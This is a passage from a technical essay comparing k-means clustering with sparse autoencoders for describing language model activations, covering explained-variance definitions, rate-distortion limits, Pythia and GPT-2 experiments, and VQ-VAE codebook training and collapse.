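$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{6 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{20 \times \tfrac{1}{4}} = \frac{14}{20} = 70\% .$$

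Each doubling of the dictionary tracks one more feature and adds five percentage points:

| Clusters | Features tracked | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 50% |
| 16,384 | 14 | 70% |
| 32,768 | 15 | 75% |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 100% |

This clustering was constructed by hand. Lloyd's algorithm would leave it unchanged if it started there, but a clustering of the same size based on an error-correcting code does slightly better and explains about 72% of the variance. A label chosen from 16,384 carries at most 14 bits about the 20 coin flips, or 0.7 bits per feature. At that rate, even the best clustering can guess each feature correctly only about 95% of the time, which caps the explained variance at about 80%.

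Each element in this dictionary stands for a particular setting of 14 features at once, so no element stands for a single feature, even though the explained variance is 70%. The first feature is present in 8,192 of the elements, but nothing in the code connects them, and the other six features aren't represented at all. Enlarging the dictionary to 1,048,576 elements raises the explained variance to 100%, but each element still stands for a combination, now a setting of all 20 features.

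Sparse autoencoders can also reduce their error by learning combinations of features when $k$ is too small. With two of these features, suppose the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common. A $k = 1$ autoencoder with $b_{\mathrm{pre}} = 0$ and its elements on the true directions reconstructs every point except $(1,1)$, where the squared error is 1, so the average error is $\tfrac{1}{4}$. If the second element points along $(1,1)$ instead, only $(0,1)$ is wrong, with a squared error of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the average drops to $\tfrac{1}{8}$. Replacing a true direction with a combination of the two therefore halves the error, even though the features are independent.

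Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same thing on a larger scale with correlated features. They generated artificial activations from 50 perpendicular directions, with 11 features present on average, and trained autoencoders with different values of $k$. At $k = 11$ the autoencoder learned the true directions. At $k = 5$ every element mixed several features, yet the error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions that could use only five at a time. An autoencoder trained with $k = 1$ also had a lower error than the true dictionary, though its elements barely resembled any feature. They prove that when $k$ is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the squared error, so training moves away from it. When they started training at $k = 2$ and gradually raised it to 11, many elements stayed wrong, whereas starting at 20 and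 gradually lowering it gave the correct features.

A one-hot dictionary is the sparsest case, $k = 1$. It bundles features because that gives the most accurate reconstruction with one active element, so a low error at small $k$ can be a sign of bundling.

### Strong features split first

Real features differ in strength, and because k-means minimizes squared error, it separates the strong ones first. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and is present half the time, its variance is $a_i^2/4$. Three independent features with strengths 4, 2 and 1 therefore have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25. With two clusters, the best split is on the strongest feature, which explains $4/5.25$, or 76%, of the variance, compared with 5% for a split on the weakest.

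No other division into two clusters can explain more than 76% of the variance. The variance a division explains is the sum, over features, of each feature's variance times its squared correlation with the cluster label. Because the features are independent, these squared correlations add up to at most 1, so the explained variance is largest when the label correlates perfectly with the highest-variance feature.

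With a third cluster, k-means can split one of the halves on the second feature, which raises the explained variance to 86%. The second feature is then visible only when the strongest one is present (or absent, depending on which half was split). Four clusters explain 95% of the variance but still don't capture the weakest feature. It first appears at five clusters, when k-means splits one of the four on it, but it never gets a cluster of its own, however many clusters there are. At eight clusters, it is present in four of them, each time combined with a different setting of the other two features.

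The gain from splitting a cluster on a feature is proportional to the number of points in the cluster and to the square of the feature's strength. A feature a quarter as strong as another is therefore worth splitting on only in clusters 16 times as large. Splitting on a rare feature also gains less, because a feature present 1% of the time has about a twenty-fifth of the variance of an equally strong feature present half the time. A dictionary of thousands of clusters could therefore miss a rare, weak feature that strongly affects what a model does next.

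Adding clusters can only divide the data more finely. Each input has exactly one label, so the average cluster in a dictionary of $N$ holds $1/N$ of the data. In an SAE with $k$ elements active per input, the average element is active on $k/N$ of the data, and some elements can stay common while others become very specific. Peng and colleagues saw this difference on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. Adding k-means clusters made the clusters smaller, while larger SAEs kept about as many broad elements as small ones and added a long tail of narrow ones. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 elements had a close match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 elements. The largest SAE had separate elements for food, potatoes and hash browns, which can all be active on the same text, whereas k-means would assign that text to a single cluster at one level of detail.

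SAEs do not always keep their broad elements. In the same experiments, an element for words beginning with "a" split as the SAE grew. Mid-sized SAEs instead had elements for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", each containing some of the general "a" direction. An element for "a" returned in the largest SAE. The split also disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active elements as the largest ones, which suggests that it happened because $k$, the number of active elements, was too low. K-means has no equivalent setting to raise, because it assigns each input to exactly one cluster.

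### When one label is the right description

This counting assumes that features combine freely. If $m$ categories are mutually exclusive, only $m$ patterns occur, or $m + 1$ if an input can belong to none of them. A one-hot dictionary then needs no more elements than a sum does and, unlike the sum, it captures the fact that only one category can apply. The one-hot description is also shorter. Identifying one of 1,024 categories takes 10 bits, while a TopK autoencoder with $k = 50$ normally activates 50 elements on every input, even if there is only one feature to describe. The surplus elements slightly reduce the remaining error but may not correspond to anything in the network.

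An example from Olah shows how describing data as sums can suggest parts that aren't there. Olah describes a dense code that represents 16 coloured shapes with four neurons, as four bits can represent 16 numbers. If the shapes are numbered arbitrarily, each neuron is active for half of them, and those shapes need not have anything in common. A dictionary of four elements can reconstruct all 16 activation vectors exactly as sums, but each element stands for an arbitrary half of the shapes. A k-means dictionary needs 16 centroids, but each one stands for a single coloured shape. Both dictionaries explain 100% of the variance, so comparing them on explained variance and dictionary size favours the four-element dictionary, even though it describes the shapes less well.

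Four independent features would produce the same 16 points, so the right description can't be determined from geometry alone. One has to look at which inputs activate each element and how later layers use it. According to Olah, a network with a given number of on-off neurons can store either exponentially many items that never occur together or only as many freely combining features as it has neurons. Real networks can mix the two, because their features combine only to a limited extent.

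A single label also suits features that almost always occur together. Suppose two equally strong features are each present half the time and agree on 98% of inputs. Two centroids, one for "both" and one for "neither", explain about 96% of the variance, and a second element would help on only one input in fifty. Peng and colleagues imagine someone whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk and who coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until a tree appears alone and has to be described as "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". The vocabulary then has as many words as it would with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description is longer. If two features always occur together in the data, no method can separate them.

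The same data can contain both distinct clusters and features that combine. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) distinguishes context features, which identify the cluster an input belongs to, from component features, which describe variation inside a cluster. When the data form many distinct clusters, a one-hot code suits the choice of cluster because each input belongs to just one, but the component features within that cluster act in combination and are suited to a sum. The division is not strict, because a model might use several context features, at different levels of abstraction, to map out one cluster.

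### Sparse autoencoders on separate clusters

If one-hot codes suit exclusive categories, SAEs might have trouble with them. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Projecting Assumptions* and argue that every SAE design assumes a particular geometry of concepts. An element's receptive field is the set of inputs on which it is active. In a ReLU autoencoder, an element is active wherever a linear score is positive, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, which sets scores below a threshold to zero. A concept can have an element to itself only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. For example, if clusters lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a threshold can isolate the first or the last but not the middle one, whereas k-means can isolate all three.

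Competition between TopK elements gives them more flexible receptive fields, but they mainly distinguish inputs by angle. Using a fixed $k$ also means assuming that every concept varies along the same number of dimensions.

As an alternative, Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE, an autoencoder whose encoder measures distances, as k-means does. It computes the squared distance from $x$ to each of its learned prototypes $w_i$ and sets

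$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \|x - w_1\|_2^2, \dots, -\lambda \|x - w_N\|_2^2\big),$$

where Sparsemax returns the closest list of non-negative weights that add up to 1, many of which are usually zero. If the nearest prototype beats the runner-up by at least $1/\lambda$ in squared distance, it gets a weight of 1 and the code is one-hot. Otherwise several nearby prototypes share the weight. A large $\lambda$ therefore gives the k-means encoder, and a smaller one lets the number of active elements vary from input to input.

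Hindupur and colleagues used clusters in the plane at different distances from the origin, so that flat boundaries could isolate the outer clusters but not the inner ones. They scored each element by F1, which is 1 when the element is active on all of a cluster's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK scored fairly low on both. SpaDE reached 1 on both, although it sometimes split a cluster in two.

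In another experiment, five clusters in 128 dimensions varied internally along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance inside a cluster only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more elements for the more complicated clusters. K-means with one centroid per cluster would label well-separated clusters perfectly but explain none of the variance inside them, so its labels would make it look better than it is.

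The pattern carried over to trained networks, though the tests were small. In a two-layer language model trained on an artificial grammar, the activations formed clusters by part of speech. SpaDE had elements that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On an image model's activations for ten image classes, SpaDE again had the elements that best matched single classes, including perfect matches for French horns and gas pumps.

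Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, such as parts of speech and picture classes. Such data favour a distance-based encoder. If only one prototype could be active at a time, that encoder would need about a million prototypes for the 20 independent features above, like any other one-hot code. The experiments still show that an SAE can miss a category that k-means would easily find, so an SAE's failure to isolate a concept is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

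## Reconstruction of language model activations: k-means against sparse autoencoders

K-means reconstructs the activations of small language models surprisingly well. If the activations were sums of hundreds of independent features of similar strength, a few thousand centroids would reconstruct them badly. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim ran k-means on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and the centroids explained 72–87% of the variance. Plain SAEs explained about as much and better ones often explained more than 90%, but they used many active elements per token, while k-means used one.

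K-means is a control that tests whether the high scores of SAEs show that activations are sums of sparse features. Heimersheim had regarded those scores as fairly solid evidence of this, because describing 512 numbers with about 100 active elements and little loss seemed to require such structure. But if the activations instead fall into clusters and SAEs score well by exploiting them, a clustering algorithm should do about as well.

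### The Pythia-70M experiment

Heimersheim took activations from layers 3 and 4 ($d = 512$) on web text in 128-token windows, and fitted 4,096 or 16,384 centroids to either 100,000 or 1 million of them. The SAEs came from the SAEBench suite and had the same dictionary sizes. The experiment dates from early 2025 or a little before, since Heimersheim's code was last active on 11 February 2025 and the post calls the SAEBench paper, which appeared that year, "upcoming".

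The code scores the centroids on 100,000 activations that were not used to fit them. With 16,384 centroids, 100,000 training activations leave only about six per centroid, so scoring on the training data would inflate the result. For example, the means of 100,000 random vectors divided at random into 16,384 groups would explain about 16% of the variance of those vectors but none of the variance of new ones, because each mean lies close to the few vectors it averages.

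Heimersheim also tried two variants. One gives the chosen centroid an amplitude, as a $k = 1$ SAE does, and it scored slightly better than plain k-means. The other first removes the leading principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and then clusters what is left. This hybrid did roughly as well as plain SAEs with 1 to 500 components removed. Its components are the same for every token, so it has almost none of the sparse structure that SAEs are meant to find. So on this model, a plain SAE's reconstruction score is weak evidence that it found the right features.

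Heimersheim said the result was not evidence for or against SAEs. On a logarithmic plot, k-means and the SAEs fell roughly on one line, as if k-means were the SAE with the fewest active elements. The SAEs may also have been weak, although they were the best Heimersheim could find for a model of about this size. Another participant in the thread asked whether the SAEs were trained on a single pass through their data while k-means made repeated passes, which would make the comparison unfair.

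### Two definitions of explained variance

The first version of the post reported stronger results for k-means, saying that it explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active elements matched it. Joshua Engels, another interpretability researcher, and Adam Karvonen of SAEBench then pointed out errors.

The serious problem was a mismatch of definitions. Heimersheim had scored k-means with the usual formula, which divides the total squared error across all activations by their total squared distance from the mean.

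The SAE scores came straight from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features. They used SAEBench's formula, which takes a ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios:

$$\text{per-sample} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{\|x_r - \hat{x}_r\|_2^2}{\|x_r - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

The per-sample formula gives more weight to activations near the mean, where the denominator is small. For example, if two activations have squared distances of 1 and 100 from the mean and squared errors of 0.5 and 10, the pooled score is $1 - 10.5/101$, or about 90%, while the per-sample score is $1 - (0.5 + 0.1)/2$, or 70%. A method scored with the pooled formula can therefore look much better than an equally good method scored with the per-sample formula.

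The smaller error was that Heimersheim forgot to subtract the mean in the denominator of the variance-explained formula, which raised the k-means scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. Engels noticed it after a separate run on Pythia explained only 60% of the variance, or 72% with Heimersheim's formula. Heimersheim's corrected scores were still above 60%, so the two runs must have differed in some other way too.

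Once Heimersheim used the pooled formula for every method, the better SAEs moved ahead of k-means. In a later post, StefanHex compared the pooled and per-sample definitions on a range of SAEs and found that the unexplained fractions were roughly proportional, with a different ratio in each layer. Either definition is therefore fine for comparing dictionaries on one layer, as long as one doesn't mix them. One reader thought the per-sample formula must be a bug, since its denominators can be close to zero and the result isn't a fraction of the variance. Researchers still use more than one measure. *SharedSAE* (2026), for example, trains on an error relative to each activation's own squared length but reports the pooled score.

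### What the extra bits buy on GPT-2

Engels repeated the comparison on GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. With 3,072 centroids, k-means explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with $k = 32$ explained about 95%. Engels warned that this was a quick check.

The SAE's description is far longer. A label chosen from 3,072 takes

$$\log_2 3{,}072 \approx 11.6 \text{ bits},$$

while naming 32 elements out of 3,072 takes

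$$\log_2 \binom{3{,}072}{32} \approx 253 \text{ bits},$$

and the SAE also needs 32 amplitudes. At 8 bits per amplitude the total is about 509 bits, or 44 times as many as k-means uses. With those extra bits, the SAE cuts the unexplained variance from 13% to 5%.

The first bits reduce the error most because they describe the directions with the most variance, so later bits reduce it less. Reducing the remaining error much further with k-means would be impractical. If that error were spread evenly over 20 directions, halving it would take about $2^{10}$ times as many centroids, or some 3 million in total. An SAE can achieve the same reduction by activating a few more elements of its existing dictionary.

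Engels also found that an SAE on GPT-2 needed about four active elements to match k-means. Engels was suspicious of this result because, with an ideal encoder, a $k = 1$ SAE can't do worse than k-means with the same number of elements. Heimersheim was similarly puzzled that SAEs with $k = 20$ did so badly on Pythia. If the SAEs' learned encoders often chose the wrong elements, some of k-means's relative success came from SAEs performing poorly at small $k$ rather than from any property of the activations.

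### How much can 16,384 centroids explain?

A score of 80% means little unless we know what k-means would score on data without clusters. The simplest such data is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives an upper limit on how well any dictionary of $N$ points can reconstruct this data.

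Let $D$ be the average squared error per coordinate. The label has $N$ possible values, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about $x$:

$$\log_2 N \;\ge\; h(x) - h(x \mid \hat{x}).$$

Here $h$ is differential entropy, which measures uncertainty about a continuous quantity, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty that $\hat{x}$ removes. For the Gaussian cloud,

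$$h(x) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2).$$

Once $\hat{x}$ is known, the remaining uncertainty about $x$ is at most the entropy of the error $x - \hat{x}$. Among all errors of average size $D$, a Gaussian error has the highest entropy, so

$$h(x \mid \hat{x}) \le \tfrac{d}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,D).$$

Subtracting gives

$$\log_2 N \ge \tfrac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{D}{\sigma^2} \ge 2^{-2\log_2 N / d}.$$

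The ratio $D/\sigma^2$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance. With $N = 16{,}384 = 2^{14}$ and $d = 512$,

$$\text{explained variance} \;\le\; 1 - 2^{-28/512} \approx 3.7\% .$$

Explaining 72% of such a cloud would take at least $2^{470}$ centroids. Pythia's activations are clearly nothing like a round cloud in 512 dimensions.

They could still be a cloud without clusters, if most of the variance lies in a few directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance in direction $i$. The best possible code spends its bits on the directions whose variance exceeds some level $\theta$, reduces the error in each of them to $\theta$, and ignores the others:

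$$\log_2 N = \sum_{\lambda_i > \theta} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}, \qquad \text{total error} = \sum_i \min(\lambda_i, \theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ with 14 bits gives the limits below, where $i$ ranks the 512 directions from most to least variable.

| Variance of the Gaussian cloud | Most that 16,384 centroids can explain |
|---|---|
| Equal in all 512 directions | 3.7% |
| Equal in 50 directions, zero elsewhere | 32% |
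| Equal in 15 directions, zero elsewhere | 73% |
| Proportional to $1/i$ | 39% |
| Proportional to $1/i^{1.5}$ | 73% |
| Proportional to $1/i^{2}$ | 90% |

K-means would fall somewhat short of these limits. Even so, a smooth cloud of points with no clusters or sparse features could produce scores like those on Pythia if its variance dropped off steeply enough across directions. A high k-means score shows that the variance is concentrated either in a few directions or around a limited number of points, but not which.

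Heimersheim reported in the thread that k-means had tentatively explained 70–85% of the variance of random data too, but had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the result. If the random vectors came from an isotropic Gaussian in 512 dimensions, that result is impossible on held-out data. If they shared the covariance of real activations, it is plausible, and would mean that k-means scores well on Pythia mostly because a few directions account for most of the variance.

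The missing mean subtraction could also have produced this result. For coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average square is $1/3$ and the variance is $1/12$. If the mean is not subtracted in the denominator, a single centroid at the mean would appear to explain 75% of the variance. The code Heimersheim published does not include the random-data test, so the covariance of the random vectors is unknown.

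A better test would compare k-means' score on held-out activations with the limit for a Gaussian with the same covariance. If k-means scored above that limit, the activations would have to contain clusters or some other structure that a Gaussian lacks. Neither Heimersheim nor Engels reported this comparison.

### Very large first-token activations

In many language models, the activation of a text's first token has a far larger norm than the others. A single centroid can capture all of these first-token activations, which could raise the reconstruction score even if k-means reconstructs the other activations poorly.

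Heimersheim's code keeps every position, so one activation in 128 belongs to a first token. Suppose the first-token activations all lie near one point, at distance $\Delta$ from the mean of the others, and the others have total variance $v$ around that mean. The first tokens then account for a share

$$s = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 128\,v}$$

of the total variance. At a distance of about 11 times the typical spread $\sqrt{v}$, $s$ is one half. If a dictionary reconstructs the first tokens perfectly and has an overall score of $E$, its score on all other tokens is only $(E - s)/(1 - s)$.

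This can hide large differences between methods. With $s = 0.8$, overall scores like those on GPT-2, 87% for k-means and 95% for the SAE, would correspond to 35% and 75% on the remaining tokens. K-means would miss most of the variation between ordinary words even though its overall score was close to the SAE's.

It is uncertain whether this happened. The per-sample formula is a partial check, because it gives first tokens only 1/128 of the weight however large their activation norms are. Heimersheim described the corrected Pythia scores as only slightly different under the two definitions, but they should have differed widely if first tokens had supplied most of the variance.

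The GPT-2 result is more doubtful. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the 256 leading directions of raw GPT-2 activations captured 74.5% of held-out variance. If the activations were Gaussian with that covariance, 3,072 centroids could not have explained more than 74.5%, yet Engels got 87%. GPT-2's activations may be strongly clustered. In the same paper, 256 clusters, each with its own 16 directions, captured 84.0%, which is some evidence for this. But the two samples may also have differed in layer, text or whether they included first tokens. Very large first-token activations in Engels's sample would easily explain the gap.

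Leaving out first tokens avoids the problem. *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* does this on Qwen2.5-7B and also scales every activation to unit length, but it doesn't report how well its centroids reconstruct the activations.

### Clusters, regions or tokens

The participants in the thread drew different conclusions. Heimersheim originally worried that SAEs may only be clustering the dataset. Researchers sometimes use them for that purpose. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains TopK SAEs with a deliberately small dictionary and a low $k$ on whole sentences of a model's reasoning, and describes the result as a clustering method for finding types of reasoning step. Clustering describes an SAE with thousands of elements and $k = 32$ less well, because very few inputs are likely to share the same 32 elements.

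One commenter didn't think it would be a problem if k-means beat SAEs, because if meaning belongs to regions of activation space rather than to directions, dividing the space into regions is a natural way to interpret it. Heimersheim replied that the important question was whether meaning does belong to regions, and that this would be a major departure from mainstream interpretability if true. Explained variance can't answer that question, since k-means can divide a featureless cloud of points into thousands of regions and still explain much of the variance.

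Another reply in the thread suggested that the result might be specific to small models. Their features may mostly reflect the current token, and since each position has exactly one token, a single label would describe each activation well. In a larger model, an activation may belong to several "clusters" at once, so describing it would require a sum of several vectors.

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) compared activations from 38,000 prompts with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. The two were very similar in every layer of every model tested, and the prompt's last token was often nearly the closest match. The comparison used cosine similarity, which a large common offset can inflate, so the paper's experiment with a lookup table is more convincing.

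The table stores a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary and adds the current token's vector to the SAE's reconstruction. It is in effect a one-hot dictionary in which the token selects the entry, so the SAE only has to reconstruct the rest of the activation. In layer 8 of GPT-2, the combination reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, while using about 25% fewer active elements.

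Dooms and Wilhelm also tried it on Pythia-1.4B, which has 20 times as many parameters as Heimersheim's model. They put the reconstructions into the model and measured the relative rise in next-token loss:

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | TopK SAE, $k = 50$ | With the token table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

So the current token still accounts for much of an activation in a model of this size. The table removes 41% of the damage in layer 12 but only 22% in layer 20, as expected if later layers depend more on context. These SAEs were trained only briefly, so the exact figures could change.

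Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, found that regions in Gemma-2-2B mostly followed token type, while those in Llama-3.1-8B stayed broad and thematic even with 32,000 regions. This difference fits the idea that larger models are less tied to tokens, but Shafran and colleagues point out that the two models also differ in architecture. The result also suggests that a larger model can still have recognisable regions, but with different contents.

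### Next-token loss and larger models

Heimersheim thought that next-token loss was a more important test than reconstruction and that SAEs might do much better on it. Neither Heimersheim nor Engels measured this loss. The remaining error of a k-means dictionary could lie in directions that don't affect later layers, or it could contain the details that distinguish one prediction from another.

Explained variance doesn't reliably show which of these is true. Gao and colleagues found that their TopK autoencoders improved on earlier designs more in next-token loss than in squared error. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs on only the part of a layer's activation that a linear map can't predict from an earlier layer. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but harmed the model's predictions less when reconstructions replaced the activations of several layers at once. The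 eight-point gap in explained variance on GPT-2 could therefore correspond to a large or a small difference in the model's predictions.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) reports both scores for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, using one active element. At layer 12, a dictionary of 203 regions with amplitudes explained 50–53% of the variance and scored 0.46–0.52 on next-token loss. The loss score is low for a measure on which even poor reconstructions tend to score well. But the dictionary is very small, with under 8 bits per label compared with 14 for Heimersheim's larger dictionaries, so the result doesn't show how k-means with 16,384 centroids would do on the same model.

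For comparing k-means with sparse autoencoders, the scale in *SharedSAE* would be more informative than one that sets its zero point at an activation of zeros. The *SharedSAE* scale gives a score of 0 to a reconstruction that preserves the model's predictions no better than the mean activation does. K-means with a single centroid also produces the mean activation, so the score would directly measure how much of the model's behaviour each additional centroid or active element restores.

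## How a codebook is trained inside a neural network

K-means fits its centroids to fixed activations. A network can also include a codebook as a layer and learn the codes along with its other weights, but then the vectors the codes must represent keep changing during training. This makes the codes harder to fit and often leaves most of them unused.

Vector quantization comes from signal processing, where Robert Gray's 1984 article "Vector Quantization" is a standard reference. A sender and a receiver hold copies of the same codebook. The sender cuts the signal into short vectors, finds the code nearest to each one and transmits only that code's number, which the receiver looks up. With 512 codes, each number takes 9 bits.

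### The VQ-VAE

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, put a codebook in the middle of an autoencoder and called the result a VQ-VAE, for vector-quantized variational autoencoder. An encoder network $E$ turns the input $x$ into a vector $u$, the quantization layer replaces $u$ with the nearest code $c$, and a decoder network $D$ rebuilds the input from $c$ alone:

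$$u = E(x), \qquad c = \text{the code } c_i \text{ with the smallest } \|u - c_i\|_2, \qquad \hat{x} = D(c).$$

$D$ can be a deep network, unlike the linear decoder of an SAE or k-means, so a code does not have to resemble the input it represents. The encoder turns an image into a grid of outputs, each with its own code, much as a language model produces one activation per token. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed images of 128 by 128 pixels into 32 by 32 grids of codes from a codebook of 512. The codes took about 43 times fewer bits than the original pixels, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier.

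They also tested whether the codes meant anything by training a model with 128 codes on raw speech, without transcripts, and matching each code to the phoneme (speech sound) it most often accompanied. The matches gave the right phoneme out of 41 in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common one. A single active code can therefore identify a category that people recognise, at least for speech, where one sound follows another.

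### Getting a gradient past the nearest code

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds that direction by working backwards from the output and multiplying the derivatives of each step. This fails at the step that picks the nearest code, because a small change in the encoder's output $u$ usually leaves the chosen code $c$ unchanged, which makes the derivative zero. At the boundary between two codes, $c$ jumps and has no derivative. The encoder therefore could not learn from the reconstruction error.

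The straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013, simply ignores the quantization step on the way back. It takes the gradient at the decoder's input and copies it to the encoder's output. In code, the decoder receives

$$u + \mathrm{sg}(c - u),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, the stop-gradient operator, leaves a value unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. The value of this expression is $c$, while its derivative with respect to $u$ is 1. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective.

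With this trick, the reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder but sends no gradient to the codes. The VQ-VAE therefore needs extra terms in its loss. With squared error for the reconstruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - D(c)\|_2^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}(u) - c\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|u - \mathrm{sg}(c)\|_2^2 .$$

The middle term is the codebook loss, which moves the chosen code towards the encoder output. The last term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder output towards the chosen code. Without it, the encoder outputs could keep growing while the codes changed too slowly to keep up. Van den Oord and colleagues used $\beta = 0.25$ and found that results hardly changed between 0.1 and 2.

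### One training step with numbers

Suppose the encoder only adds an offset $a = 1.2$ to its input, the decoder only adds an offset $b = 0$, and the codes are 2 and 4. The encoder maps the input $x = 2$ to $u = 3.2$. The nearest code is 4, so the output is 4 and the squared error is $(4-2)^2 = 4$.

Moving $u$ from 3.2 to 3.1 would leave the output at 4, so the true gradient for the encoder is zero. The gradient at the decoder's input is $2(4-2) = 4$, and the straight-through estimator copies it to $u$. The commitment loss adds $0.25 \times 2(3.2 - 4) = -0.4$, which pulls $u$ the other way, towards the code it currently uses. With a learning rate of 0.1, each quantity moves by a tenth of its gradient:

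| Quantity | Gradient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder offset $a$ | $4 - 0.4 = 3.6$ | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Chosen code | $2(4 - 3.2) = 1.6$ | 4 | 3.84 |
| Other code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Decoder offset $b$ | $2(4 - 2) = 4$ | 0 | −0.4 |

On the next forward pass, $u = 2.84$, which is nearer to 2 than to 3.84, so the layer switches codes. The output becomes $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$, and the squared error falls from 4 to 0.16. The copied gradient moved the encoder towards a better code, even though it was not a true derivative of the error.

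The gradient was also too large. Without quantization, the decoder would have received 3.2 and the gradient would have been $2(3.2 - 2) = 2.4$ instead of 4. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh et al., 2023) calls this difference the gradient gap. For a smooth decoder, the gap is at most proportional to the distance between $u$ and its code, so straight-through training is reliable only while the codes fit the encoder outputs well.

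### Moving averages as online k-means

If the encoder outputs were fixed, the codebook loss would be the k-means objective, and each code would belong at the mean of its outputs. Training uses small batches, however, so the full mean is never available at one step. Van den Oord and colleagues describe an alternative to the codebook loss (though they did not use it in their own experiments) that keeps a running count $N_i$ and a running sum $m_i$ for each code:

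$$N_i \leftarrow \gamma N_i + (1-\gamma)\,n_i, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} u_{ij}, \qquad c_i = \frac{m_i}{N_i}.$$

Here $u_{i1}, \dots, u_{in_i}$ are the outputs in the current batch that are nearest to code $i$, and $\gamma$ is typically 0.99. A code that receives its usual share of the batch moves about 1% of the way to the mean of its new outputs. This is the averaging step of Lloyd's algorithm, spread over many batches, with older outputs given less and less weight.

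Huh and colleagues point out that a simple version of this update is the same as gradient descent on the codebook loss. In the example above, the chosen code moved from 4 to $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 3.2 = 3.84$, a weighted average of its old position and the encoder output. Neither method moves a code that no output chose. In the moving-average version, an unused code's count and sum shrink by the same factor, so their ratio, which is the code's position, stays the same.

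### Codebook collapse

Many codebooks end up with most of their codes unused, a failure called codebook collapse. *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) reports that VQGAN, an image model built on the VQ-VAE, used only 1.4% of its 65,536 codes on the ImageNet photographs. With only about 900 codes in use, each label carries less than 10 bits, while a label from the full codebook could carry at most 16. Moving-average updates raised usage to 4.5%.

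The example shows how a code dies. After the update, $x = 2$ no longer uses the code at 3.84. The update also changed the encoder's outputs for inputs that were not in the batch. An input of 1.9 had an output of 3.1 and would have used the same code when it was at 4, but its output is now 2.74, which is nearer to 2. If no other input's output lands near 3.84, that code gets no more gradients and stays where it is while the encoder keeps changing.

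Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this account in *Beyond Stationarity*. Each training step changes the encoder's output for every input but moves only the codes chosen in that batch. They infer that larger batches should reduce collapse by updating more codes at each step, and their experiments support this.

Bad starting positions may also contribute to the collapse, but they can't fully explain it. *NSVQ* trained an autoencoder without quantization until it converged, then fitted a codebook to its outputs with k-means. The codes would have been almost stable if the encoder had been frozen, but once training resumed with quantization, the encoder kept drifting and the share of codes in use fell. In another test, raising the encoder's learning rate increased the drift and made the collapse much worse. Collapse can also reinforce itself, because having fewer live codes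 increases the distances between $u$ and $c$, which makes the straight-through gradients less accurate.

Huh and colleagues compared several remedies on an image classifier with 1,024 codes. They started the codes either at k-means centroids or at random positions:

| Remedy | Codes used, accuracy (k-means start) | Codes used, accuracy (random start) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4%, 67.0% | 6.8%, 59.3% |
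| Choosing codes with some randomness | 87.8%, 67.3% | 16.3%, 60.8% |
| Rerunning k-means every epoch | 99.2%, 63.7% | 99.0%, 62.7% |
| Replacing unused codes | 99.8%, 69.3% | 99.9%, 68.6% |

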